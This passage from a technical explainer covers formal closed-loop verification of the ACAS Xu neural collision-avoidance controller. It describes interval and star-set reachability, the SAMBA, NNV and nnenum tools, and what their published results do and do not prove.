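Ordinary numerical error can have the same effect. When Julian and Kochenderfer used Reluplex for the mountain car, it reported 344,130 possible actions, three more than ReluVal. All three came from points just outside the cell being checked, which Reluplex accepted because it allows a small error at the edges. Tightening the tolerance removed them. Testing 100 random points in each cell instead missed one action that could occur. Missing an action is more serious than adding one, because it can make an unsafe system appear safe,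 while an extra action can cause a false alarm.

A small error in a bound matters more when the controller chooses among advisories than when it outputs a number. Suppose a controller outputs a turn rate directly, and the analyst's bound on it is wrong by 0.1 degrees per second. At 700 ft/s, this displaces the ownship by less than a foot in the first second. But if a slightly loose bound admits SR where only SL can occur, after one second the false branch is 37 ft and six degrees of heading away from the true one, and it continues with the wrong network. This can happen in many places because the two best scores in the ACAS Xu table are often nearly tied.

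### What merging brings back

Two states on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still follow trajectories that separate permanently. In the example on a line, ownships that start at −0.01 and 0.01 are 40.02 apart after 20 steps. For an aircraft flying at 700 ft/s, turning strong left (SL) instead of strong right (SR) for 20 seconds changes its final position by about 13,400 ft and its heading by 120 degrees.

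An analyst with too many branches can replace several sets with one larger set that contains them all. This keeps the analysis sound because no reachable state is lost, but the larger set usually contains states that none of the original sets did. On the line, the two branches after the first step are $[1, 1.6]$ and $[-1.6, -1)$. The smallest interval that contains both is $[-1.6, 1.6]$, which has the intruder in the middle. Merging therefore adds back the states that the controller had avoided by choosing a direction.

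Merging only sets with the same advisory keeps the analysis from running the wrong network, but the merged set can still include a collision that none of the original sets contains. In Clavière and colleagues' experiment, every encounter starts with the command COC and with the intruder somewhere on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship. A single box containing all these starting positions would also contain the centre of the circle, where the ownship is, and so would include a collision before either aircraft had moved.

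Merging sets may not even save work, because the merged set is more likely to straddle a decision boundary a second later and can then produce more branches than the smaller sets would have.

Methods that round every set outward to a fixed grid of cells in effect merge sets at each step. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that when a cell overlaps its own successor, the analysis has to allow for the system staying in that cell forever, even if every real trajectory soon leaves it. With coarse cells, their mountain car would seem to get stuck on the hillside, although its engine has just enough power there to keep climbing. They had to divide the cells in that area until none overlapped its own successor.

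### Proofs about single networks do not add up

Alternating strong turns satisfy $\phi_3$ at every decision without avoiding the intruder, and a variant of the controller on the line fails in the same way. All three of the original controller's networks satisfy the property "from any position within 0.5 of the intruder, the advisory moves the ownship out of that zone in one step", because every move has length 1. The variant replaces the last two networks with ones that always reverse, so that L follows R and R follows L. The new networks also satisfy the property, but an ownship that starts at 0.3 moves to 1.3 and then back to 0.3, which is a collision.

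Checking networks one at a time can also make a safe system look unsafe. In the original controller, the network used after an L outputs L at $x = 1.2$, which would be disastrous because it would move the ownship to 0.2. But the complete system never uses this network at 1.2, because no L move takes the ownship there.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out regions in which each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to search for unsafe advisories and found thousands. Each is evidence of a fault in a network and a good reason to retrain it. But it takes a closed-loop analysis to determine whether an encounter can reach the state where the network gives the unsafe advisory, with the same previous advisory in effect.

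The ACAS Xu networks satisfy $\phi_3$ wherever it applies, but the closed-loop system can still behave dangerously. Bak and Tran found an encounter in which the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turns it back into that path.

A sequence of advisories can fail even when each one is reasonable. In their 2019 study of reachability, Julian and Kochenderfer give an example with VerticalCAS and a pilot who may be following any advisory from the last three seconds. The ownship is slightly below the intruder, so the system advises a descent. The pilot is still following an older advisory and climbs above the intruder. Climbing further is now the better option, so the system advises a climb, but by this time the pilot has begun to follow the outdated advice to descend. The cycle repeats until the aircraft have a near midair collision (NMAC).

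Julian and Kochenderfer had a similar concern about HorizontalCAS when they allowed for errors of up to 5% in the intruder's position. In many cells, both SL and SR were then possible after every previous advisory, so they could not rule out an endless series of reversals. However, the analysis assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so the combination of states needed for such a series may not exist.

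Some properties carry over between decisions because their conclusion at one decision is strong enough to serve as the assumption for the next one. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) uses a property called safeability, which comes from earlier work on ACAS X. It requires that if a safe advisory exists now, the controller never issues an advisory that leads to a state without one. Once this holds for every network, we can apply it again at each decision. The paper's experiments cover two previous advisories of a vertical system, COC and a climb of at least 1,500 ft per minute. A proof for the whole loop would also need the property for all the other previous advisories.

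A *switched system* changes between several laws of motion. Engineers knew long before anyone used neural networks as controllers that switching between two stable laws can produce an unstable system. To prove that a system settles down, they often look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a separate function for each mode and adds a condition for each ordered pair of modes, which must hold wherever the system can switch from the first to the second. Separate proofs about each network do not include these conditions. With five advisories, there can be 20 such pairs.

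The methods do not transfer directly to collision avoidance, because an encounter has no equilibrium to settle at and the aim is only to stay out of the NMAC cylinder. It is also hard to describe where ACAS Xu switches, because that depends on ties between the scores of networks with 300 ReLUs each.

A more basic limit comes from the theory of hybrid systems. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable when the aircraft's motion is non-linear, with or without neural networks, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. They therefore look for an over-approximation tight enough to exclude collisions, and accept that some safe encounters may remain unproved.

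### Tools built for one network

Most software for closed-loop verification is designed for a simpler controller. Clavière and colleagues reviewed the existing methods in 2020 and found that these methods assumed a single network, which takes in the sampled state and outputs the command. Newer work still makes this assumption. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system as having one network that outputs real numbers, which a matrix feeds into the equations of motion. This definition doesn't include a previous advisory that selects the network or a step that picks the lowest score.

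*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) combines the controller with a learned model of the motion, so the whole loop becomes one ReLU network that an exact tool can analyse like any other. For ACAS Xu, however, the paper reports checking the open-loop property $\phi_3$.

The ACAS Xu loop cannot take this form exactly because ReLU networks are continuous, while the commanded turn rate jumps from 3 degrees per second in one direction to 3 degrees per second in the other wherever SL and SR tie for the lowest score. A ReLU network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, and somewhere on that slope it outputs a turn rate of zero. In some encounters near the boundary, the modeled ownship would therefore fly straight ahead when the real controller would have turned it hard left or right.

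Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore had to extend NNV to split a set when several advisories are possible and pair each part with its own advisory. For NNV, they also added the distance and the two angles to the equations of motion, which raised the number of variables from six to nine.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. On the line, we can divide $[-0.6, 0.6]$ into three equal pieces without knowing where the decision boundary is. Only the middle piece, $[-0.2, 0.2]$, straddles it. Applying both advisories to that whole piece gives $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[-1.2, -0.8]$, both at a safe distance. As long as we remember the advisories, the proof succeeds without splitting the set at the boundary. The results still include some impossible states, but these no longer reach the intruder.

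Computing time rises steeply with the number of variables. Clavière and colleagues divided the starting circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's headings into 316 ranges, which made 198,764 boxes. When a proof failed, they split the box into eight, repeatedly if necessary. The analysis took about 12 days and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states, with both speeds fixed. Dividing the full range of speeds into steps of only 100 ft/s would multiply the number of boxes by 132, and at the same average time per box the analysis would take more than four years on the same computer. The boxes are independent, so more computers would help. But *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of combinatorial explosion among the main practical limits of methods that divide the state space into discrete parts.

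Cutting sets at the decision boundaries avoids impossible combinations of state and advisory. In the example on the line, this took a single cut at 0. The boundary of an ACAS Xu network is a surface made of many flat pieces, because the network follows a different linear formula for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. One cut can therefore leave many fragments. Cutting a box along a slope also leaves pieces that aren't boxes, so the method needs more flexible shapes, which take longer to process. And because the networks receive distances and angles, a surface that is flat in their inputs is curved in terms of the aircraft's positions, so sets with flat sides can only approximate the cut.

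Joining boxes that have the same command keeps the number of branches under control. Clavière and colleagues set a limit on the number of boxes, and whenever it is exceeded, they join the two with the same command whose centres are closest. The computing time then grows in proportion to the number of decisions instead of exponentially. They used a limit of five, the lowest possible, since there are five commands and boxes with different commands must stay separate. If all five commands can occur, each has just one box, no matter how far apart the encounters inside it are. With a higher limit, the analysis would have added fewer impossible states but taken longer, and it might have proved safety for more than 90.3% of the starting states.

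Analysts can also stop following encounters that have ended. Once per second, Clavière and colleagues check each box and drop it if the intruder is more than 8,000 ft away in every state the box contains. The proof therefore covers each encounter only until it ends. An intruder that comes back counts as a new encounter, and the starting set includes it only if the ownship's command has returned to COC by then.

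## Following boxes of states forward, one advisory at a time

A verifier can limit the number of branches by starting from many small sets of encounters, following each set forward in time, and recording which advisory goes with it. Clavière and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure and proved it sound. It applies to any system in which a controller picks one command from a finite list every period and the last command selects the network. They describe their ACAS Xu results as the first sound safety guarantees for the whole loop with neural networks.

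### Boxes and commands

Clavière and colleagues write a symbolic state, which pairs a box of aircraft states with one command, as $([s], u)$. They give this example:

$$[s] = [-20, 0] \times [8000, 8500] \times [3.10, 3.14] \times [700, 700] \times [600, 600], \qquad u = \text{COC}.$$

The first two intervals are the intruder's distance to the right of the ownship ($x$) and ahead of it ($y$), in feet. The third is the intruder's heading relative to the ownship, and the last two are the aircraft's speeds. Together they describe an intruder more than a mile ahead, flying almost straight at an ownship that holds its course.

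A *symbolic set* is a finite list of symbolic states and represents the union of the states they contain. Let $\tilde R_j$ be the symbolic set at decision $j$. To get $\tilde R_{j+1}$, the procedure takes each symbolic state in $\tilde R_j$, encloses the motion during the coming second, and works out which commands could follow. These two calculations are independent because a new command takes effect one second late in this model, so the old command determines the motion during this second, while the state at the start of the second determines the next command.

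### Enclosing the motion

*Validated simulation* computes boxes that provably contain every trajectory from a starting box, allowing for numerical error, whereas an ordinary simulator computes one approximate trajectory. For each period, the validated method produces a large box that contains the whole motion and a smaller one that contains the states at the end. The large box is used to check for collisions, and the small one is used to continue the analysis.

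Clavière and colleagues presented the equations of motion on slides in November 2020:

$$\dot x = -v_{int}\sin\psi, \qquad \dot y = v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own}, \qquad \dot\psi = -u,$$

with both speeds constant. In the example above, the command is COC, so $\psi$ does not change. The intruder drifts to the left at between 1 and 25 ft/s and approaches at about 1,300 ft/s. After one second it is somewhere between 6,700 and 7,201 ft ahead, and between 1 and 45 ft to the left. The box for the whole second has to reach from 6,700 to 8,500 ft ahead.

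The collision check needs the larger box because a head-on intruder can cross the 1,000-ft-wide collision circle in less than 0.8 seconds. A check once per second could miss the crossing, so Clavière and colleagues do not consider Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier analysis totally sound.

In a turn, the rates of change vary during the second. The program DynIBEX handles this in two steps, which are easier to follow in an invented example with one variable. Suppose $\dot z = -0.1z$ and $z$ starts in $[1, 1.1]$.

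1. **Guess a box for the whole period and test it.** Try $[0.8, 1.2]$. As long as $z$ stays there, its rate of change lies between −0.12 and −0.08, so within one second it can only reach values in $[0.88, 1.1]$. This range lies inside the guess, and a fixed-point theorem (Banach's) then guarantees that no trajectory leaves it. If the range had stuck out, the program would have had to try a larger box or a shorter period.
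2. **Compute a tighter box for the end.** A simple numerical method, Euler's, follows the initial slope for one second and gives $[0.9, 0.99]$. Its error is half the second derivative, $0.01z$, at some moment during the second. Since $z$ stays in $[0.88, 1.1]$, the error is between 0.0044 and 0.0055. Adding it gives $[0.9044, 0.9955]$, and the exact answer is about $[0.9048, 0.9953]$.

A box that contains every position the intruder can reach may also contain positions it can't. Suppose that during one second an intruder moves diagonally from 150 ft to the right and 740 ft ahead of the ownship, to 740 ft to the right and 150 ft ahead. It never comes closer than 629 ft to the ownship, but the smallest box around its path has a corner only 212 ft away, so the check can't rule out a collision. Clavière and colleagues therefore divide each second into ten shorter steps and enclose each step separately.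 In this example, the ten smaller boxes fit the path more closely, and none of their corners is closer than 589 ft.

The equations on the slides omit the rotation of the coordinate axes. The controller needs the intruder's direction relative to the ownship's nose, so $x$ and $y$ have to be measured along axes that turn with the ownship. When the ownship turns left, an intruder ahead moves to the right in these coordinates, which adds $uy$ to $\dot x$ and $-ux$ to $\dot y$ (with $u$ in radians per second). In a strong turn with the intruder 8,000 ft ahead, the missing term in $\dot x$ is about 419 ft/s. Without these terms, an ownship could never steer around a stationary object, because $\dot y$ would be $-v_{own}$ whatever the command. The slides call the model simplified, and the program behind the experiment may well include the terms. If it doesn't, the results below describe aircraft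 that don't respond to turns as real aircraft do.

### Bounding the scores

The command $u$ of a symbolic state selects the network $\lambda(u)$. The procedure must then find which advisories this network could issue anywhere in the box.

*Abstract interpretation* means running a program on sets of values instead of single values. Each operation is replaced by one that returns a set containing every possible result. In the example, the pre-processing turns the box into a distance between 8,000 and about 8,500 ft and a direction between 0 and 0.0025 radians to the left. For a unit in the network with inputs $x_i \in [l_i, h_i]$, weights $w_i$ and offset $b$, the smallest possible sum is

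$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, h_i,$$

and exchanging $l_i$ and $h_i$ gives the largest. The ReLU then replaces a negative bound by zero. Repeating this for each layer produces an interval for each of the five scores.

These bounds are quick to compute but ignore that units depend on the same inputs. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, $x+1$ and $2x+1$, both always active. The first lies in $[1, 2]$ and the second in $[1, 3]$. If the score is the second minus the first, interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 2]$, but the difference simplifies to $x$, so the score actually lies in $[0, 1]$.

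ReluVal, which Clavière and colleagues use for the networks, avoids much of this loss by carrying formulas in the inputs from layer to layer and substituting numbers as late as possible. Here it would subtract $x+1$ from $2x+1$ and find the exact range. A unit that is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others has no single linear formula, so the bounds become looser there. A smaller box usually has fewer such units. The general technique has remained competitive. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes another tool based on abstract interpretation, which came second in that year's neural network verification competition.

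Suppose the intervals for the five scores are as follows, with the lowest score winning:

| Advisory | Score interval (invented) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 0.8 to 1.4 | no |
| WL | 0.2 to 0.6 | yes |
| WR | 0.5 to 0.9 | yes |
| SL | 0.1 to 0.8 | yes |
| SR | 0.7 to 1.1 | no |

WL has the smallest upper bound, 0.6, so COC and SR, which always score above 0.6 in this box, can never be chosen. WR stays on the list because it might score 0.5 where WL scores 0.6, although the box may contain no state where both happen.

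The procedure now creates three symbolic states, one each for WL, WR and SL. All three share the box that validated simulation computed for the end of the second. They differ in how the ownship turns over the next second and in which network makes the next decision.

The procedure never splits a box where the advice changes. If the network advises WL in one half and SL in the other, the analysis still applies both turns to the whole box. As with the controller on the line, this avoids false alarms only if the starting boxes are small enough.

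### Why no encounter escapes

Clavière and colleagues prove by induction that $\tilde R_j$ contains every state an unfinished encounter can be in at decision $j$. They show that the claim holds at the start and that, if it holds at one decision, it also holds at the next.

At the start, the boxes cover all permitted encounters by construction. Suppose the claim holds at decision $j$, and take any real encounter still going on at decision $j+1$. At decision $j$ its state was in some symbolic state $([s], u)$. Validated simulation encloses every trajectory from $[s]$ under $u$, so one second later the aircraft are inside the new box. The true scores lie inside their intervals, and the winning score is no higher than any other. Its lower bound therefore can't exceed another advisory's upper bound, so the procedure kept the winning advisory. The new box paired with this advisory is in $\tilde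 R_{j+1}$, so the encounter is still covered. By the same argument, the large boxes cover every moment between decisions.

If none of the large boxes touches the collision circle, no real encounter that begins in the starting set can enter the circle. The theorem assumes that validated simulation and abstract interpretation are sound, so it does not protect against a programming error in DynIBEX or ReluVal.

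Joining symbolic states does not affect the proof. With the experiment's limit of five states, the analysis of one starting box over 20 seconds needs at most 96 network evaluations and 960 short simulation steps. However, the rule for choosing which pair to join measures the distance between the centres of two boxes by adding squared differences in feet to squared differences in radians. As written, flying in exactly opposite directions counts for as much as being three feet apart. Two boxes at almost the same place with very different headings may therefore be joined into one box that allows every heading in between.

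Dropping boxes that are entirely out of range is sound too. If a real encounter leaves the range and comes back between two decisions, the analysis keeps following it, which can only add states. The algorithm returns "safe" only if the boxes avoid the collision circle and all of them are out of range by the last decision.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

For the ACAS Xu networks, Clavière and colleagues chose the following set-up:

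| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Altitude | same for both aircraft, so $\tau = 0$ |
| Networks | 5, one per previous advisory |
| Start | intruder detected at 8,000 ft, command COC |
| Speeds | ownship 700 ft/s, intruder 600 ft/s |
| Collision | distance below 500 ft |
| End of encounter | distance above 8,000 ft |
| Time horizon | 20 decisions, one per second |

Each of the 198,764 starting boxes covers 80 ft of the detection circle and 0.01 radians of heading. Splitting a failed box into eight meant halving it in $x$, $y$ and $\psi$. They did this at most twice, so one starting box could become 64 smaller ones. If $n_d$ is the number of boxes proved safe after $d$ rounds of splitting, the share proved is

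$$c = \frac{100}{198{,}764}\left(n_0 + \frac{n_1}{8} + \frac{n_2}{64}\right).$$

This formula gives the 90.3% reported earlier. The computation took 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores. The percentage is a share of boxes and cannot be read as a probability, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the circle.

Unproved boxes are more common when the intruder starts ahead on the left or ahead on the right. The share proved in these two regions is around 75%, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. Proofs there also took about 50,000 seconds for every 500 ft of the circle, compared with 1,000 seconds or less in the other regions. Clavière and colleagues conclude that the most critical encounters may be those where the intruder comes from one side, not from straight ahead. The results are roughly the same on the left and right, which they consider a reason for some trust in the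 controller because the problem is also symmetric. They suggest using the map of unproved boxes to decide where to collect more training data, or when to switch to a more robust controller during flight.

The 90.3% somewhat overstates the result because the starting set includes encounters that are trivially safe. At each position, the set includes every heading that points into the circle, which is half of all headings. But whether the intruder comes closer also depends on the ownship's motion. An intruder directly behind the ownship flies 100 ft/s slower, so it drops out of range immediately whatever its heading. According to the equations of motion, the intruder immediately moves away in about 31% of the starting set. If the analysis proved all of these encounters safe, the unproved 9.7% amounts to about 14% of the encounters in which the aircraft approach each other.

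The starting set also leaves out some encounters that matter. For example, it excludes an intruder straight ahead on the same heading, because that intruder is pointed out of the circle, even though the ownship is catching up at 100 ft/s. The ownship would take 75 seconds to get within 500 ft, well beyond the 20-second horizon.

### An unproved box is not a collision

Proving that the system is unsafe requires a counterexample, a single starting state whose trajectory ends in a collision, and the procedure never produces one. When a large box overlaps the collision circle, the overlap may consist entirely of states that the aircraft can't reach. These unreachable states could come from the corners of a box, an advisory that the score bounds failed to rule out, or a join.

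The second condition for success provides another explanation, unrelated to danger. Suppose the intruder starts 60 degrees to the left, on a heading 40 degrees to the right of the ownship's. If neither aircraft turned, they would come within 500 ft after about 17 seconds, so the advice matters in this encounter. But the intruder would need 35 seconds to cross the whole circle. Even if the controller avoids the collision, the intruder may still be in range after 20 seconds, and then the algorithm can't return "safe".

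Such cases could be common. If both aircraft flew straight, about 12% of the starting set would stay in range for more than 20 seconds. The share would be about 15% in the regions ahead on the left and ahead on the right, where roughly 25% was left unproved. The controller's turns would change these figures, so they don't show how many proofs failed for this reason. Clavière and colleagues report only one figure for both kinds of failure, so a longer horizon would be a simple way to test whether these regions are really the most critical.

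Smaller boxes might settle some of the remaining cases but would take more computation. For the others, Clavière and colleagues propose adding a search for unsafe trajectories. Bak and Tran later found collisions by working backward, but these don't show which of the remaining boxes are unsafe, because Bak and Tran's model has no one-second delay and their encounters include other speeds and altitudes.

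### From a prototype to a tool

The group later changed both its software and the questions it used the software to study. *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2021) lists DeepPoly as an alternative to ReluVal. DeepPoly bounds each unit above and below with linear formulas, even when the unit may be either active or inactive.

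Clavière's doctoral thesis also compares the neural controller directly with the table it replaces. According to *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), the defence announcement from the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, this work can help to build a hybrid controller that combines the networks with the original table to keep most of the memory savings without losing safe behaviour.

The procedure became a tool called SAMBA. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022), in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*, tested it against two other tools, NNV and VENMAS, on 225 problems. Each problem consisted of a starting state, some uncertainty about it, and a time horizon. The problems came from ACAS Xu, from a vertical collision avoidance system called VCAS, and from a cart balancing a pole.

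At least one of the tools solved 97.3% of the problems. This is not an improvement on the earlier 90.3%, because the new problems are selected, separate cases that don't cover a whole starting set. VENMAS represents the problem exactly, as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works only for linear motion, so it could not handle ACAS Xu or the cart. On VCAS, it became too slow for long horizons.

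SAMBA's sets are less precise than NNV's, and which of the two performed better depended on the system. NNV did better on VCAS because its tighter sets kept the number of branches from exploding. Computing more precise sets can therefore save time overall, even though each set takes more work. The group also found that NNV spent 5% of its time on the networks and 95% on enclosing the motion.

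## Star sets, test encounters and general-purpose tools

Boxes are quick to compute with, but they fit badly around a turn and cannot follow a slanted decision boundary. NNV and nnenum, the two tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied to ACAS Xu, use *star sets* instead. A star set can have slanted sides, so a tool can cut it exactly where the advisory changes and give each piece its own advisory.

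### What a star set is

A star set has a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a list of linear constraints on $m$ coefficients. It contains every point

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \quad\text{with}\quad C\alpha \le d.$$

The constraints determine which coefficients are allowed, and the centre and basis vectors turn each allowed $\alpha$ into a point. Every convex polytope (a shape with flat sides and no dents) can be described this way. The set is empty if no $\alpha$ satisfies the constraints, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can check this.

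A tool needs to do two things with these sets. The first is to apply an affine map, which multiplies every point by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Writing $V$ for the matrix of basis vectors, we get

$$W(c + V\alpha) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)\alpha.$$

The result is a star set with a new centre and new basis vectors, and the constraints stay the same. The second is to keep only the points on one side of a flat boundary, $g^\top x \le e$. Substituting for $x$ gives

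$$(g^\top V)\,\alpha \le e - g^\top c,$$

which is one more linear constraint on $\alpha$. Neither operation adds or loses a single point. Boxes fail at both. If we rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and if we cut off a corner diagonally, what remains is not a box.

These two operations are enough to handle a whole ReLU network. Each layer applies an affine map, and each ReLU splits its input at a boundary, leaving one side unchanged and setting the other to zero. Choosing the lowest score only requires comparing linear functions.

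### One ReLU and three advisories

An invented network with two inputs shows the cuts. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. As a star set, this square has its centre at the origin and basis vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the coefficients are the inputs themselves. The first layer computes

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The basis vectors become $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the square turns into a diamond with corners at $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$.

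Now a ReLU replaces negative values of $z_1$ by zero, while $z_2$ passes through unchanged. Since $z_1$ can have either sign in this set, the tool cuts the diamond in two:

- **Active** ($x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$): nothing changes, which leaves a triangle with corners $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(2,0)$.
- **Inactive** ($x_1 + x_2 \le 0$): $z_1$ becomes 0. The basis vectors are now $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so this half collapses to the line from $(0,-2)$ to $(0,2)$.

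Suppose the network scores three advisories, left (L), right (R) and COC, as

$$y_L = z_2, \qquad y_R = -z_2, \qquad y_{COC} = 1 - z_1,$$

and the lowest score wins. COC wins where $1 - z_1 \le z_2$ and $1 - z_1 \le -z_2$. On the inactive piece $z_1$ is 0, so $z_2$ would have to be at least 1 and at most −1, and the set is empty. On the active piece, substituting the inputs reduces the two conditions to $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$ and $x_2 \ge \tfrac12$. The other advisories work the same way:

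| ReLU | Advisory | Inputs that lead there |
|---|---|---|
| active | COC | $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$, $x_2 \ge \tfrac12$ |
| active | L | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 \le x_2$, $x_1 \le \tfrac12$ |
| active | R | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $x_2 \le x_1$, $x_2 \le \tfrac12$ |
| inactive | L | $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 \le x_2$ |
| inactive | R | $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, $x_2 \le x_1$ |

The coefficients keep the same meaning in every layer, so a constraint the tool adds in the last layer also constrains the inputs. The original square therefore splits into a small corner that gets COC, the remaining area above the diagonal, which gets L, and the remaining area below it, which gets R. The ReLU has cut the L region in two although both parts get the same advisory, so an exact analysis can produce more pieces than there are advisories.

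Bounding each score separately would not rule out any advisory here, because the scores for L and R both range from −2 to 2 and the score for COC ranges from −1 to 1. A box analysis would therefore apply all three advisories to the entire square, although COC occurs in only a sixteenth of it.

### Distances and angles are not linear

Star sets cannot exactly represent the aircraft's turning motion in ACAS Xu or the conversion of positions into the distance $\rho$ and the angles $\theta$ and $\psi$. The two tools handle the conversion differently.

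NNV treats $\rho$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ as three extra state variables with their own equations of motion. If $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the intruder's position minus the ownship's, differentiating the formulas for the inputs gives

$$\dot\rho = \frac{\Delta x\,\Delta\dot x + \Delta y\,\Delta\dot y}{\rho}, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{\Delta x\,\Delta\dot y - \Delta y\,\Delta\dot x}{\rho^2} - \dot\theta_{own}, \qquad \dot\psi = \dot\theta_{int} - \dot\theta_{own}.$$

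The network's inputs are now coordinates of the state, so an affine map can extract them, but the tool has to enclose the solutions of a harder set of equations. The enclosure also treats $\rho$ as a separate variable, so it can contain states in which $\rho$ differs from the actual distance between the two positions.

For each control period, NNV goes through these steps:

1. Enclose the motion under the advisory in force, in steps of 0.05 seconds.
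2. Report a possible collision if $\rho$ can fall below 500 ft.
3. Read off and normalise the inputs, and run the network for the previous advisory.
4. Find every advisory that could have the lowest score, and pair each with its part of the set.
5. Record which earlier set each new one came from.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues keep this record so that the number of sets does not explode and the results stay tighter.

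The other tool, nnenum, keeps the original six variables and replaces the nonlinear formulas with linear ones, fitted numerically around each star set. Their accuracy depends on the size of the set. For example, suppose the intruder is 43,736 ft straight ahead of the set's centre. If the ownship is 5,000 ft to one side of the centre, the distance is 44,021 ft, but the linear formula still gives 43,736 ft, an error of 285 ft. At 250 ft to one side, the error is only 0.7 ft.

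### Ten encounters

The study's test cases all have the two aircraft at the same altitude, which leaves 5 of the 45 networks. To construct a case, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose the intruder's direction, speed and distance and a time $T$ until the collision, then calculated the ownship's speed and the relative heading from the law of sines:

$$|\psi| = \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho\,\sin|\theta|}{T\,v_{int}}\right), \qquad v_{own} = \frac{v_{int}\,\sin(\pi - |\theta| - |\psi|)}{\sin|\theta|}.$$

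For an intruder 43,736 ft directly to the left, flying at 1,050 ft/s, and $T = 100$ seconds, this gives a relative heading of 0.43 radians to the right and an ownship speed of 954.6 ft/s. The last column below follows from the speeds and headings listed in the study.

| Encounter | Intruder's direction | Distance (ft) | Ownship / intruder speed (ft/s) | Collision if neither turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
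| Left abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 / 1,050 | after 100 s |
| Intruder tail chase | directly behind | 43,736 | 462.6 / 900 | after 100 s |
| Right gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 / 200 | none |
| Left gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 / 600 | after 100 s |
| Left closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 / 300 | after 437 s |
| Right abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 / 750 | after 100 s |
| Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 / 1,145 | after 100 s |
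| Right closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 / 450 | after 100 s |
| Ownship tail chase | straight ahead | 43,736 | 497.4 / 60 | after 100 s |
| Head-on | straight ahead | 120,000 | 600 / 600 | after 100 s |

With the listed values, the aircraft in the "right gaining" encounter would pass about 4,500 ft apart rather than collide. The ownship would have to fly at about 116 ft/s instead of 100 ft/s for them to meet.

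In every case except the head-on one, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues justify this with US visual flight rules, which assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound aircraft, so opposing traffic is usually at least 1,000 ft apart vertically. Flying in similar directions also makes the cases easier. In eight of the ten, the aircraft approach each other at less than 440 ft/s, compared with about 1,550 ft/s in the collision that Bak and Tran printed in full.

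The control period is two seconds, although ACAS Xu makes a decision every second. The ownship therefore holds each turn for twice as long, and in the head-on encounter the aircraft come 2,400 ft closer between decisions. Halving the number of decisions reduces the computation needed for the analysis, but it also changes the closed loop, so verification results for the two-second version do not apply to the one-second version.

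### What the two tools established

Both tools reported all ten encounters as safe. What the verdicts cover differs a good deal:

| | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain starting position of the ownship | ±100 ft in both directions (one direction in the intruder tail chase) | ±5,000 ft by ±200 ft |
| Start of the analysis | shortly before the first alert | the listed encounter |
| Enclosure of the motion | over-approximation | local linear approximation |

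Manzanas Lopez and colleagues first simulated each encounter from its listed position, then moved the starting point forward along the simulated path to a moment when the controller would still issue COC for at least two more decisions. They added the uncertainty of ±100 ft at this later point, and NNV started from there. The proof therefore covers a square 200 ft wide around one simulated position, with both speeds and both headings known exactly. If they had added the uncertainty at the listed position, the set would have had more time to grow before the first turn.

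They also repeated each NNV analysis with the whole encounter rotated, usually by 90 degrees. Rotation doesn't affect the controller, which receives only relative positions and headings, but it can affect NNV's results because the tool encloses the motion along fixed axes.

The advice in these encounters looks sensible. When the intruder came from one side, the ownship turned towards the other. It turned right in the head-on encounter and when it was catching up with a slow intruder. With the intruder directly behind, the advisory was either strong left or weak right, depending on the ownship's exact sideways position. This is the encounter where NNV ran out of memory and where $\theta$ jumps inside the starting set.

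The starting set for nnenum covers 100 times the area of NNV's square, but the tool could still follow every sequence of advisories because exact cutting adds branches at each decision instead of multiplying them. Suppose a strip of positions is 10,000 ft wide and the advice changes at two places along it at every decision. The first decision cuts the strip into three pieces. At the second, each change falls in only one of those pieces, so the result is five pieces, not nine. After 20 decisions there are 41 pieces, whereas cutting every piece in three each time would give about 3.5 billion. Real networks don't follow this count exactly, since each piece may use a different network with its own boundaries. The count also fails if the enclosures grow between decisions until the pieces overlap, which would explain NNV's trouble with the tail chase.

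Even a starting set this large contains many easy cases. In the head-on encounter, the starting positions vary sideways by ±5,000 ft, and only the middle tenth of them would lead to a collision if neither aircraft turned.

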